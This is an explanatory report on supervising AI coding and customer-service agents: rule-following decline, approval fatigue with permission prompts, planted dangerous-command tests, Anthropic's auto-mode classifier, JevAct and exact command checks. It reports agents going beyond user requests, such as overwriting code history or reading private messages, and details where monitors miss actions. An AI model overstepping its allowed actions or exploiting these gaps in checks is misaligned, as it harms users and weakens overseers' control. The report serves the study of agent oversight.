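Models show something closer to fatigue when they have to follow a rule for a long time. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which models' accuracy in following even a single rule fell by more than 11% over a 50-turn conversation. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) measures the "fatigue capacity" of seven smaller models, which is the answer length at which a model applies a rule correctly only half the time. For the weakest model, this was 197 words. Unlike a tired nurse, a model can recover at once if somebody repeats the instructions.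 In one study that Kutomanov describes, restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points.

In Vasileva's experiment, software removed combinations of rules that were impossible to satisfy, so conflicting rules had little chance to cause problems. At 12 rules, it rejected about 98% of the combinations it drew. A company that adds a rule after each accident has no such filter, so contradictions could matter more in practice than in the laboratory. None of these experiments tested whether stock phrases replace checking.

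The strongest models in these tests date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may be able to follow more rules at once. GPT-5.5, the best of them, could follow six of Vasileva's rules together more often than not, while 12 of the 15 models could manage two at most. Planning before writing made no difference, and letting a model correct its text or make five attempts allowed it to follow only one or two more rules.

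These results may not carry over to an agent's safety checks. A model writing an essay must follow all the rules in the same text, but an agent can do its checks one after another. A developer can also give each check to a separate copy of the model that sees no other instructions, whereas a hospital can't bring in a new nurse for every item. A better test would remove the database's backup and require some agents to complete one written check and others five or 20. If agents with longer lists deleted the database more often, that would be direct evidence for the prediction.

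### Why 97% approval proves little

Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these permission prompts. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

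A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 100 were dangerous and a user rejected only those, the approval rate would still be 99%. Someone who rejects 3% of prompts could be catching every dangerous command. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything, though a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command that lists the files in a folder.

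Users describe a mixture of care and habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read the requests carefully and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These self-reports probably overstate how careful users are.

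Some users turn off the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users may have learned when the agent is reliable, or they may be tired of approving actions.

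### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic also ran a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but weren't told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The displayed text was fake, so approving it did no harm.

The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). An automated check that Anthropic was developing blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the automated check missed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943.

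Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this drop, but testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. Repetition also can't explain most of the failures, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and they might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agent work longer without interruption. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 54% of planted errors that surgical teams in Mainz challenged, and it is much stronger evidence of poor scrutiny than the approval rate.

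People without a software background did better in a different kind of test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. The prompts were in plain language, and there was far more to catch than a single command in a long session. Some participants probably also approved overreaching actions because they were happy with them. In this group, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome, but only 35% allowed it to read private messages.

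Fewer prompts did not make people more vigilant. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only 39.6% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. That rate is partly a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" for private data got no prompts about it, but this doesn't explain why the group blocked fewer of the seven actions overall. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan didn't test this.

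### Careful reviewers who miss the fault

People can approve bad actions even when they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the results, but these checks did not give them the evidence to find defects that caused no visible error. They were about equally confident whether they did well or badly at finding a task's defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display of an agent's steps, which helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but did not make their final answers meaningfully more accurate.

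Prompts often lack the information a reviewer needs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Its researchers examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these and the prompt had been uninformative in 31, with some reports involving both. A more attentive user could have prevented few of the failures that involved uninformative prompts.

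### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic has largely replaced the prompts with an automated check called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans since August 2026. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder need no check. Most other actions go to a second language model, which quickly decides whether to allow or block them. If the first decision is to block, the model reconsiders with written reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and the check doesn't depend on whether the agent's own reasoning is faithful.

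The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets a larger number of dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions and 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Arrangement | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

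The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history.

Results from real use also favour auto mode. Among sessions Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

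### JevAct and the moments that matter

An AI customer service agent does many things that need no check, such as looking up a booking. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a system that intervenes only at write calls and hand-offs. A write call changes something, for example by cancelling a flight. In a hand-off, the agent gives up and either transfers the customer to a person or tells them nothing more can be done.

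Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the company's policy into short computer programs and yes/no questions. When the agent proposes a write call, the programs check facts in the records, such as whether the customer made the booking within the last 24 hours. A separate model, Kev, answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel. If a check fails, JevAct discards the proposal and reports the problem to the agent. Before a hand-off, Kev checks for troubleshooting steps that the agent has not tried.

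The researchers compared several versions on 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No checks | 50% |
| Every write call sent back once, right or wrong | 50% |
| Kev's questions only | 57% |
| Programs only | 68% |
| Programs and Kev's questions | 72% |

Selective checking helped GPT-4.1 more than sending everything back, which gave no benefit. This suggests that the agent needed feedback on what was wrong. However, this was a single run, and the difference between 68% and 72% is only two tasks. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending everything back worked as well as the full system's selective checking. Both raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts from 32% to 42%.

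All eight agents improved on tasks about faulty phone service, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 17 percentage points. But the gain did not appear when the researchers changed the model that played the customer.

JevAct also lets many wrong actions through. The researchers labelled 260 write calls from the airline tasks and found 101 wrong. Kev's questions caught 32 of the wrong calls, with only two false alarms. For 42 of the 101, no question covered the mistake, because the questions came from the company's policy and these calls went against the customer's request. If the agent's write calls keep failing the checks, JevAct sends back two and then lets the next one through unchecked.

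JevAct's filter against false alarms can also remove useful checks. The designers assumed that real violations are rare, so they dropped any write-call question that flagged more than 10% of past calls with high confidence. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. The filter makes sense for badly worded questions, but if agents often break a particular rule, it also removes the question that would catch them. The assumption that violations are rare looks doubtful, since 39% of the calls in the labelled sample were wrong.

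### Exact checks and guesses

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) separates checks that cannot wrongly reject a complete, valid action from checks that involve some guesswork. The first part of the study tested 9,930 shell commands, one-fifth of them valid. Each of the others had one fault: bad syntax, a nonexistent program, an invalid long option, or an invalid short option.

The computer can determine exactly whether a command's syntax is valid and whether the program exists. These two checks raised no false alarms and caught half of the faulty commands, because half had one of those two faults. To check the options, Althoubi's software compared them with each program's help text, which is often incomplete. Adding this check raised the share of faults caught to 95.8%, but it also rejected 10% of the valid commands.

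Althoubi then stopped the software from flagging one ambiguous type of option. False alarms fell to 7%, and the software caught as many faults as before. However, none of the planted faults was of that type, so the test could not have shown whether the change would make the software miss faults. Althoubi proposes letting the exact checks block a command and having the option check only issue a warning. As with hospital monitors, most alarms would be false if faults were rare. If one command in 100 were faulty, about seven in eight alarms would be false.

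The second part of the study covered 640 changes to computer code. An agent that replaces code by line number, such as lines 40 to 52, will overwrite the wrong lines if somebody has added a line above them, usually without an error message. A one-line shift corrupted 99.1% of files this way. Althoubi's safer method searches for the surrounding code and makes no change if the match is unclear. It made one unnoticed mistake in 8,320 trials, but completed only 51% of the single changes in altered files, compared with 98% for a more permissive method.

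When a check blocks an action, the agent has to try again, which is usually better than risking hidden damage. But these checks establish only that the computer can carry out an action as written, so a valid command can still delete the wrong database.

### The cost of skipping a check

A selective system can fail because the check misses a dangerous action or because the action never reaches the check. If 90% of dangerous actions reach a check that catches 89% of them, the system stops about 80%. That would be worse than a careful person who reviewed everything and caught 95%, but far better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%. An automated check as good as Anthropic's would match the testers even if only about 15% of dangerous actions reached it. Whether selective checking is an improvement therefore depends on how well people were actually doing the checks it replaces.

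What to skip also depends on what counts as harm. JevAct ignores actions that only read information, yet two of the seven excessive actions in Yan's study were reading someone's bank transactions and reading their private messages. Auto mode skips edits inside the project folder, where an edit by line number could silently corrupt a file. Version control keeps earlier copies, so the damage can be undone, but only if somebody notices it.

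A missed check is also harder to detect than a false alarm. Users complain when software blocks a harmless command, but nobody hears about a dangerous one that it never examined. Developers who respond only to complaints will tend to skip more and more checks. They could correct for this by sending a random sample of skipped actions to a careful reviewer. If one skipped action in 1,000 were harmful, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful action.
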